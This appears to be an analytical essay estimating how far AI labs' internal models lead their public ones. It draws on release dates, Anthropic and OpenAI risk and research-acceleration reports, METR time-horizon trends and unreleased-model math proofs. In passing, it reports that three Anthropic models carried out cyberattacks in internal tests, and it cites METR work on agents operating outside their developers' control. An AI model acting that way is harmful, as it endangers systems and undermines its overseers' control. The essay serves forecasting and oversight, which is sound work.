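The most useful figure for the capability gap is probably 105 days, the time the public waited for a model at least as good as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview in cybersecurity and autonomous work. The release lag for Mythos 5 is unknown, since Anthropic mentions "extensive internal use" before the launch but doesn't say when it began.

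Even 105 days understates the delay for some kinds of work. In cybersecurity, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed those requests to the older model. The classifiers did the same for frontier AI development, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips, so outside users got the older model for work that Anthropic's researchers could do with the new one. In September, Fable 5.1 relaxed the cybersecurity limits somewhat by letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities. A public release can therefore end the delay for office work but not for AI research.

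The export controls account for 19 of the 127 days. They aren't evidence that Anthropic wanted to keep the model to itself, and they also interrupted some internal use. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Separating delays that a lab chose from delays that a government imposed helps in forecasting the lab's next release, but it doesn't matter for estimating the capability gap, because the public goes without the model either way.

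### How long the lag usually is

A reasonable working estimate of the delay is two to six weeks for an update to an existing model. One to three months is more plausible for a newly pretrained model, because the lab has more new behaviour to test and more safeguards to build. The dated cases don't contradict these ranges, though most give only a minimum delay. The 105 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 slightly exceed the longer range.

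*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from late June 2026 about giving outside safety researchers better access, predicts a longer delay, with public models probably trailing the best internal ones by three to six months. It argues that delays hardly mattered before Mythos, because successive models were so similar that using the older one for a few weeks was little handicap. It also predicts that delays will grow, mainly because governments will take part in release decisions and move slowly.

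Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, also saw the gap widening. He said releases were slowing and that Anthropic had finished training a model called "Metis" in February but had not officially launched it, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, a Chinese summary of his remarks from 19 August 2026. "Metis" may well be a garbled "Mythos", since Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview that month, so a list of hidden models that includes both might count the same model twice. The slowdown also looked less severe two weeks later, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI announced Astra in the same week.

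The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The shorter ones measure how long a typical model waits for release, while the longer ones compare the best internal model, even if it never goes on sale, with the best public one. These measures can differ a lot when a lab has several unreleased models at once. If staff at Halden, the invented lab, start using a better model every 60 days and customers get each one 40 days later, staff have a better model than customers two-thirds of the time. If the lag rises to 90 days, staff are always at least one model ahead, and they are two ahead half the time.

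In both cases Halden's customers get a new model every 60 days, so frequent releases don't prove that the lag is short. *The Release Clock* (2026) calculates that the average time between frontier releases across the major labs fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. This decline is good evidence of competition, but a lab could release a model every month after using each one privately for half a year.

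#### The models missing from the average

A list of released models leaves out the longest lags. Suppose Halden's staff have started using ten models. The lab released eight of them after one month each and one after five months, and it has withheld the tenth for eight months so far. The average lag of the nine released models is 1.4 months. Including the tenth raises the average to 2.1 months, which is a minimum because the tenth model's lag is still growing. An average of released models would never include Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't intend to release.

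Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They record each survivor's time as "at least" so many months instead of dropping the patient, and a forecaster can treat withheld models the same way. A forecaster can also use the median lag, which stays known as long as the lab has released more than half its models. Halden's median lag is one month with or without the tenth model. But the median describes a typical model, and the one a lab withholds may be its most capable.

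Recent models can also create a false trend, because those with long lags aren't public yet. Suppose half of all models reach the public one month after staff first use them, half take six months, and this never changes. Of the models staff first used two to five months ago, only the fast half are out. Their average lag is one month, although the true average for the group is 3.5. A chart of lags by the date staff first used each model would therefore seem to show labs speeding up in the latest months.

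Published dates of first internal use may also be biased in the other direction, overrepresenting long delays, because labs choose which dates to disclose. Anthropic gave an exact starting date for internal use of Mythos Preview in a passage explaining why its release process was unusual. Labs have less reason to give a date for a routine update that staff used for two weeks before release.

### What a month is worth

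METR's time horizon offers a fairly simple way to convert a lag into a difference in ability. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. If time horizons double at a steady rate, a lab that is ahead by a given lag has an advantage of:

$$\text{factor} = 2^{\,\text{lag}/\text{doubling time}}$$

In March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of about seven months for AI time horizons. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* summarises a January 2026 revision that put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (4.3 months). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had fallen to 3.6 months by November.

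| Doubling time | One-month lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.3 months | 1.17 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3.6 months | 1.21 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

At the latest rate of growth in time horizons, a three-month lag produces about the same capability gap as a six-month lag at the rate METR reported in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If a lab is three months ahead and its internal model lies on the trend, that model's time horizon would be about 48 hours.

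Some of the apparent acceleration comes from better measurement. The January revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 without any change in the models. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that revision, put the current pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The November estimate shows no slowdown so far.

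The conversion also assumes that the internal model improves at the trend's average rate. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's gains exceeded its previous trend, so the formula would understate the gap in that case. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the factors may not apply to other kinds of work.

A changing lag can distort the trend because public data use each model's release date. If the lag grows from two months to three over a year, the models released that year reflect only 11 months of internal progress. A public doubling time of 3.6 months would then correspond to an internal doubling time of 3.3 months.

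*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that a broader index of ability was also rising roughly twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier rate, a three-month lag represents as much progress as six months used to, or about four to nine months across the whole range.

If AI speeds up research enough, a fixed lag could have a far larger effect. *Model access for third-parties* uses figures from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The model projects that in June 2028 the best internal AI will make software research 2.8 times as fast, while outsiders with a three-month-old model will get a speed-up of roughly 2. By February 2029, with the same three-month lag, the figures are 84 and 9. The ratio of the insiders' speed-up to the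 outsiders' therefore rises from 1.4 to about 9 in eight months. These figures come from one speculative model, and the essay says they probably overstate the difference, because outsiders will often do work that AI speeds up less than software research.

### Incentives to wait and incentives to sell

The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argues that the lag will also grow in calendar time. In Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, he weighs what the leading lab gains from a release against the work it requires. That work includes classifiers, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal review and public relations. The lab must also train a public model in skills that customers want but that don't help build the next model, such as making slides. In his view, as AI research speeds up, each week that staff spend on this work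 delays something more valuable.

Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI could start to automate some office jobs from end to end within a year or two. If every launch threatens another group of workers, labs may fear a government crackdown, which they could avoid by using the model only internally. A lab that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's sales. Patel wants labs to keep each model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor.

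Labs also have a motive to delay release because it denies rivals the help of a strong model, as Delaney and Acharya describe. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay that opposes long delays, agrees and adds that rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers. It tentatively concludes that the benefits of release outweigh this, but a lab focused on its lead could decide otherwise. Safety concerns may also lengthen delays, since staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly fear that some internal models are too dangerous to release (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

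The reasons to release a model quickly are mostly financial. Anthropic's compute bills are rising steeply, and a model that only its staff can use brings in no revenue to pay for them. Customers can also leave quickly, as ChatGPT's shrinking share of American prompts in early 2026 suggests. A withheld model also loses commercial value, because rivals may soon offer one that is equally good.

A reader of *Model access for third-parties* raised this objection, asking how labs could keep revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. Another suggested that labs could keep improving the models already on sale and making them cheaper, while keeping the largest new ones for themselves. The essay's author added that labs could raise capital by giving investors private demonstrations, and put the chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on wide sale at perhaps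 10%. Fable 5.1, which outperforms Fable 5 on most tests, went on general sale about two months later, so Mythos-level models were not the last generation on wide sale.

Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 suggests that commercial pressure to release quickly is strong. The company said it had prioritised its classifiers' robustness and coverage over their precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly". It accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests, which could annoy customers.

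But those classifiers weaken the argument that commercial incentives will keep the gap from widening. Anthropic could earn money from Fable 5 while keeping the new model's help with frontier AI development for its own staff. If other labs do the same, release lags could stay short while the gap between internal and public capability in AI research grows. *Model access for third-parties* predicted that safeguards would contribute little to the gap, but several researchers replied that safeguards were already blocking legitimate safety and strategy work.

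The gap in capability will probably widen if progress keeps accelerating, because the same delay would then cover a larger gain in ability. Patel's prediction about the length of the delay is less certain. The delay for Mythos Preview was long by the standards of 2025, but Fable 5.1 followed within three months of Fable 5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were still selling models close to their best in September. The clearest evidence for his view would be longer intervals between a lab's major releases, with a bigger jump in ability at each one, while the lab's internal use of AI kept growing.

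### How much weight release dates can bear

A published date of first internal use is direct evidence of the release lag. It is less direct evidence of the capability gap, because estimating the gap from the lag depends on the pace of progress and on which version of the model staff were using.

Evidence of the delay usually appears only when the delay is over or nearly over. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had started using Mythos Preview in February, six weeks earlier. Forecasters can therefore use release dates to measure the delay before the last launch, but they have to assume that today's unreleased models are following a similar schedule.

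The dated cases come almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has only one entry for Google, in which outside testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024. Even evaluators with privileged access can't always fill these gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

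Inventing a date for the start of internal use would be risky for a lab, because hundreds of employees could contradict it. A lab can more easily choose a convenient definition, such as counting from wide internal availability instead of from the first engineers' use, or give no date. If a lab gives no date, a sensible default is to assume that its best internal model is one to four months ahead of its best public one. The estimate should be longer if the model has dangerous abilities or a government is involved in the release, and forecasters should allow for some models having no release date.

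## Company reports on internal models and their use by staff

Anthropic and OpenAI now voluntarily publish some information that release dates don't provide. Anthropic describes unreleased models in periodic risk reports, and OpenAI has twice published figures on how much its researchers use AI agents. These disclosures are some of the most direct public evidence about internal models, but each company decides what to measure and what to leave out.

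### Who writes risk reports and who checks them

In a risk report, a company sets out how its models could cause severe harm, what safeguards it has, and how much risk it thinks remains. Unlike a system card, which usually accompanies the release of one model, a risk report covers the models a company is using on a given date, so it can describe a model that never goes on sale.

Anthropic's own staff write its reports. The company piloted the format in 2025, using evidence up to 20 August. The first full edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), described the situation as of February. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered only Mythos Preview. The August edition was 186 pages long. The reports usually come out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

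The public versions are incomplete. In April, Anthropic said it had removed text that could help people misuse its models, and commercially sensitive text that offered too little public benefit to justify publishing it. Its technical employees and an internal Stress-Testing Team could read the full version, and it planned to show that version to some outside reviewers. It asks reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. Several of the cuts are in passages about training, such as how Anthropic checks the tasks it trains models on. Those passages would be especially relevant to an outsider trying to work out how the company uses its research compute.

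Outside scrutiny has varied from one report to the next. Anthropic gave METR all the text redacted from the pilot (Anthropic, 2025). After reading the February report and some non-public material, METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed one section as part of a wider investigation, but its verdict came out twelve weeks after the report.

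### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic published the August report on the 14th and included information up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's best public model on 15 July was Fable 5, the more restricted version of Mythos 5. The report described two further models.

Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely inside or outside the company. Staff found Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, and they used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, other agent work and generating training data.

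Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 looks small on one internal measure and much larger on another. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of overall capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. If METR's latest doubling time applies, a month's lead means time horizons about a fifth longer. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

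The researcher test may be noisy, though. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on it, 4.5 points above Mythos 5, even though Anthropic considered Mythos 5 modestly better at autonomous work. Model 2 leads Mythos Preview by 8 points, compared with 12.5 points over Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates Model 2's lead, because Anthropic had little reason to train an internal model in the broad range of skills that customers want.

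He also infers that Model 2 was several ordinary releases ahead for internal purposes, since Anthropic compared it with the very large step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That seems too strong, because Anthropic said only that the new step was smaller, and it could have been slightly or much smaller. Anthropic's phrase "somewhat more capable" and the index score both suggest a modest lead.

According to Axios, Anthropic said it kept Model 2 in-house because it was one of the "many different exploratory versions of models" that the company routinely trains and tests without intending to release. If so, the existence of an unreleased model is weak evidence of a large capability gap, because a lab would have several at almost any time. But this explanation fits Model 1 better than Model 2, since labs don't ordinarily use an experimental model for a large part of their daily engineering work.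 Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons for not releasing Model 2, including that it was too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors.

Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests and that one of them was unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE. Incident reports can therefore reveal an internal model before a risk report does, though they seldom include test scores that would help readers judge how capable it is.

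A reasonable estimate of the gap in general capability on 15 July is about one month. The gap was wider for AI research, because Fable 5 passed requests about frontier AI development to the older Opus 4.8. Neither estimate holds for long. Fable 5.1 went on sale on 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5. Anthropic's public models would have gained about four points in those 12 weeks at 1.5 points a month, enough to overtake Model 2. By then Anthropic's staff may well have had a newer model.

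### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the same report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. According to Benzinga, Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast.

Both statements can be true. If writing code took 30% of the time in a research project and AI cut that to nothing, the project would still take 70% as long as before, a speed-up of 1.43 times. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the project's total time, which would also require saving time on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them. The share of code that Claude writes is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research.

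Anthropic picked a factor of two because that is its warning threshold. It thinks AI systems improving themselves may become a serious concern once progress is twice as fast as it was before AI sped it up. In the public report, Anthropic said it had not reached this point, but was less confident of this than before.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

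METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said in November that the threshold appeared to have been passed.

A reader of the public report could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.2 or 1.9. The wording was a small clue, because a company far below a threshold has good reason to say so, and one that says only that it is below may be close. Forecasters should give more weight to the upper part of the range when a lab uses such wording.

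METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when other labs' models are included.

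This measures total progress, whereas Anthropic's statement was about AI's contribution. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates, it alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half, the factor is under 1.5. Either result is consistent with what Anthropic said publicly in August. So is the estimate of at least 1.5 that Anthropic gave in late September in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

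Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. It also doesn't measure the share of compute used. Anthropic put AI-driven research at about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July, when Claude's share of the work was presumably between the February and August figures.

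### OpenAI's research acceleration reports

OpenAI released its first report on 6 September 2026. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A second report followed on 18 November. The table combines the main figures from the two reports with a March spending figure from the investor Tunguz.

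| Measure | March 2026 | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices | $14 | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | below 1 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Success on delegated 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | – | 46% |
| Success on delegated 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | – | 35% |

The August figure for agent-workdays is total agent running time divided by total human labour in the research organisation. The October figure is an average per researcher, so the two measures may not match exactly. Both measure running time, including any that agents waste.

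The success rates come from tasks that researchers handed to agents, and the task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks had changed since March, and this could have a large effect. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones in both months. If routine tasks make up 26% of what researchers delegate in March and 72% in October, the success rate rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

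The mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise in success rates. In September OpenAI said that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, which should have lowered success rates if anything. The classification of outcomes is also uncertain, because OpenAI used an AI agent to judge them in that report and dropped cases where the agent couldn't tell. People still did a lot of steering, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention.

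These rates are not directly comparable with METR's time horizons, probably because real research tasks have vaguer goals and depend on more knowledge of the company's systems than tasks with checkable answers. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks looks like a time horizon of about three hours, while METR found that public models reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. A direct comparison would therefore imply that OpenAI's staff had much worse models than its customers. Forecasters could use these rates to estimate the capability gap only if OpenAI ran its public models on the same tasks.

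OpenAI's interviews give a little evidence about how staff use internal models. Researchers complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop", and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that staff value the tools highly, but it doesn't separate the value of unreleased models from that of almost unlimited use of released ones.

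### Turning the median into a compute bill

OpenAI's daily figure seems to allow an estimate of internal inference. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, a researcher uses $600,000 of AI a year. If the research organisation has 1,000 members, which is only a guess, the total is $600 million a year. That is 1.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on compute in 2026.

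Multiplying the median by headcount understates total use, because a few people use far more than the rest. In August, median use among researchers was over $600 and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. The top tenth therefore added at least $700 to the average, and the next four-tenths, who each used at least $600, added at least another $240. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average was at least $940, or 1.6 times the median. If usage follows a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits spending, the average was about 6.3 times the median. By June, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of daily Codex users were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

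List prices, by contrast, overstate the cost of internal use, because they are what an outside customer would pay. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it costs to run the work internally. If OpenAI's margin on serving customers is close to Anthropic's apparent 85%, the cost might be as little as 15% of the list price.

Headcount is the other unknown. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the number could be a good deal larger than the number of scientists. The full calculation is:

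$$\text{annual cost} = \text{people} \times \text{days} \times \text{median use} \times \frac{\text{average}}{\text{median}} \times \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{list price}}$$

Assuming that usage was as uneven in October as in August, plausible inputs give wildly different answers:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Days a year | 250 | 250 | 365 |
| Average ÷ median | 1.6 | 3 | 6.3 |
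| Cost ÷ list price | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Annual cost | $72m | $540m | $5.5bn |
| Share of $50bn | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% |

The high estimate is more than 70 times the low one. All three estimates also omit some internal inference, because OpenAI's figures cover most but not all use of coding agents. For example, the figures wouldn't include anything outside the research organisation, or a job that generates training data without going through one of the counted tools.

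Anthropic's 12% of R&D compute, or about 8% to 9% of its total compute, would fall towards the top of this range. The companies may differ that much, or Anthropic's category may be broader. If a forecaster needs an estimate for OpenAI in October, roughly 1% to 5% of total compute seems reasonable, with low confidence.

The figures are better for tracking growth, though the median is flawed here too, because it rises faster than the total when ordinary researchers catch up with the heaviest users. The median rose roughly 40-fold between late March and mid-August, then another fourfold by October, which is still about a doubling every month. Agent running time rose only about 1.8-fold between August and October. Agents may have been using more tokens per hour or more expensive models, but ordinary researchers were probably also catching up. OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing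 the average or, better still, internal inference as a share of its compute.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American labs appear to publish much less about their internal models and how staff use them. Google's most useful figure comes from Pichai, who said in May that its internal developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day. At about $5 per million tokens, a rough average of what customers pay, that would be worth $15 million a day. The middle estimate for OpenAI's researchers in October is $7.2 million a day at list prices. But Google's figure covers developers across a much bigger company, and it doesn't show how much of the use was DeepMind's or which models the developers were running.

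Google and Meta took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents inside labs, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the four weeks from 16 February and concerns the risk of agents operating outside their developers' control. METR said the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Repeating the assessment would help fill the gap in coverage, although it was designed to assess danger, not to measure compute or the capability gap.

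xAI, now SpaceXAI, was not among the participants. Elon Musk has said that it has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, according to Mowshowitz. If so, nobody at the company has the obvious job of writing a risk report.

If Anthropic published a new risk report without naming any model better than its public ones, that would be real evidence that the capability gap between its internal and public models is small, because Anthropic has described such models before. A forecaster should hardly change their estimate of xAI's gap if xAI publishes nothing, since it would probably publish nothing whether the gap was large or small.

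### Motives to overstate and understate

OpenAI, which sells agents, repeated the 3.1 agent-workday figure in an essay for business customers about how much more work AI could make worthwhile. Large figures may also attract investors and help recruit researchers who want generous access to compute. There is also a political motive, because evidence of fast automation strengthens the case for the rules Pachocki wants.

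Anthropic has some of the same motives, but the two versions of its August report show that its public wording leaned toward caution instead. Admitting that it might already have doubled its research speed would have invited questions from regulators about the company's own threshold. Competition from rivals is another reason for caution, and Anthropic cited it to explain its redactions from METR's November assessment.

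Even so, Anthropic disclosed several things it could have kept quiet. In its August report, it revealed that Model 2 existed and that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over 11 months while its bioweapon filters were off. Mowshowitz thought better of the company for this, as long as it wasn't leaving out the worst. Embarrassing admissions make the rest of a report more believable, but they can't show that it is complete.

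The bias likely depends on the kind of statement. Counts of agent hours and dollars at list prices probably overstate AI's role, while companies probably err toward saying they haven't crossed their own danger thresholds. Neither tendency is strong enough to justify ignoring the numbers.

### Directness, timeliness, coverage and distortion

A company's statement that its staff heavily use a better model than any on sale is about as direct as evidence of a capability gap can be. The size of the gap is less certain because estimates of it rely on internal tests that outsiders can't run. These reports are only indirect evidence of the share of compute that goes to research, since staff use covers only internal inference and converting it to compute takes several guesses.

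The reports are recent by the standards of company accounts, but slow for something that changes every month:

| Document | Latest information | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | 15 July | 14 August | 30 days |
| METR's review of its R&D section | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |
| OpenAI's first research report | Mid-August | 6 September | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's second research report | October | 18 November | At least 18 days |

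By early December, the information in the August risk report was nearly five months old. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would have grown about 2.5-fold over that period. Forecasters can therefore use the report to estimate how large the capability gap was in July, but Model 2 may no longer have been Anthropic's best model by December.

The detailed material comes from only two companies, which measure different things. Anthropic's 26% is the share of research work that Claude led, while OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so readers can't use these figures to rank the two labs.

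Outside access makes it risky for companies to invent figures, at least at Anthropic, where METR has compared the public text with the private one. Outside access hasn't prevented selective wording. A dated statement about a named model deserves the most weight, followed by a count with a published definition. A phrase such as "significantly faster" deserves much less, and a forecaster should treat it as covering a range of values.

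## Results and test scores from unreleased models

Labs sometimes publish work by an unreleased model, such as a mathematical proof. Outsiders can check a proof themselves, whereas with a risk report they must rely on the company's description of the model. If no public model can produce the same proof, it gives a lower bound on the lab's internal capability on that kind of problem, at the date and cost of producing the proof.

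### How a result sets a minimum

The capability gap on a task is at least the difference between two levels of performance:

$$\text{gap} \geq \text{best published internal result} - \text{best result possible with a public model}$$

A checked proof shows that a lab's internal model can do the task. It is much harder to show that a public model can't, because a few failed attempts don't rule it out. Someone else might succeed by giving the public model more time or better instructions, and the gap between the two models would then shrink or vanish.

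Readers also need to know how many problems a model attempted to judge a reported success. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 hard problems has a 63% chance of solving at least one. If the lab announces only that success, the model will look far more capable than it is. OpenAI avoided this problem in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) by sharing an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in a research-level mathematics challenge.

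OpenAI was less open about failures in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited ten results to an internal version of Astra and estimated that the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the API prices of Sol, another OpenAI model. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many attempts had failed. If it had tried 1,000 problems at the same average cost, the search would have cost $200,000.

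The August results also help to date Astra. Willison wrote about them on 1 August, 33 days before OpenAI announced the model, so the release lag was at least that long. The security change of 7 August gives a minimum lag of only 27 days.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder, the model worked under exam conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or other tools, and three former Olympiad winners graded its proofs. Grok 4, a new public model from xAI, earned 11.9% of the points, or about 5 out of 42.

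The gap looked much smaller within days, when two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, instructed Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro to write proofs, search them for errors and revise them. With this procedure it solved five of the six problems, as many as OpenAI's model. In late November the Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a downloadable model that also solved five. The public therefore waited a few days for a match if a public model with an elaborate procedure around it counts, or about four months if it doesn't.

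OpenAI's score was also partly due to extra computing time. One of its researchers told Scientific American that towards the end of the project the team had let the model think for hours, which produced "surprising gains". The announcement was good evidence of what OpenAI could do with a new model and a lot of computing time, but weaker evidence that the model itself was far ahead of everything on sale.

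### The proofs of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results, including proofs of two famous conjectures in computer science. The first, the Unique Games Conjecture, is roughly that it is extremely hard to find even a poor approximate solution to a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once. The second, L = BPL, is that a computer with very little memory gains no power from making random choices.

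OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed its results to an "internal frontier model" that the company was still working to release. The same model had produced the proof, published on 8 September in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

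The Navier–Stokes effort began on 1 September, two days before OpenAI announced Astra, so OpenAI already had a better model when it launched its new flagship. By 6 October, OpenAI had kept that model from the public for at least 35 days. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, may or may not be the same model.

The average October result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The two famous proofs may have taken far more computing power. But an ordinary subscriber could use as much as the typical result took, so the model, rather than the amount of computing power, probably made the difference. OpenAI also published statistics on how many problems it had attempted, which makes the October results better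 evidence than the August ones.

The Navier–Stokes proof took a larger effort. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of setting agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify.

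OpenAI had started after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after the company had received information about their work. Knowing that a problem has just been solved, and perhaps roughly how, makes it much easier to solve. The proof therefore sets a minimum for what the model could do with that knowledge. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work also raises the estimate of what public models can do, at least with a year of expert help.

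The same episode shows why a lab's silence doesn't put an upper limit on what its models can do. OpenAI's model could quite possibly have found the proof before September, but nobody had asked it to. Labs can also withhold results they already have. On 11 September the computer scientist Dor Minzer began receiving messages that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). If the rumours were right, a forecaster who took OpenAI's silence to mean that it had no proof would have been wrong for at least 25 days.

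### A better model, more computing time or better tools

A high score from an unreleased system can come from a better model, more computing time or better software around the model, and the software can have a very large effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, compares two setups for the same model on a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. With the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. OpenAI's setup preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work.

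| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's setup scored 98.6% with Astra, while outsiders got 62.7% from the same model. If OpenAI had attributed its score to a secret model, the difference would have looked like a 36-point capability gap. OpenAI's setup was also a third cheaper at maximum effort, so higher spending doesn't explain its higher score.

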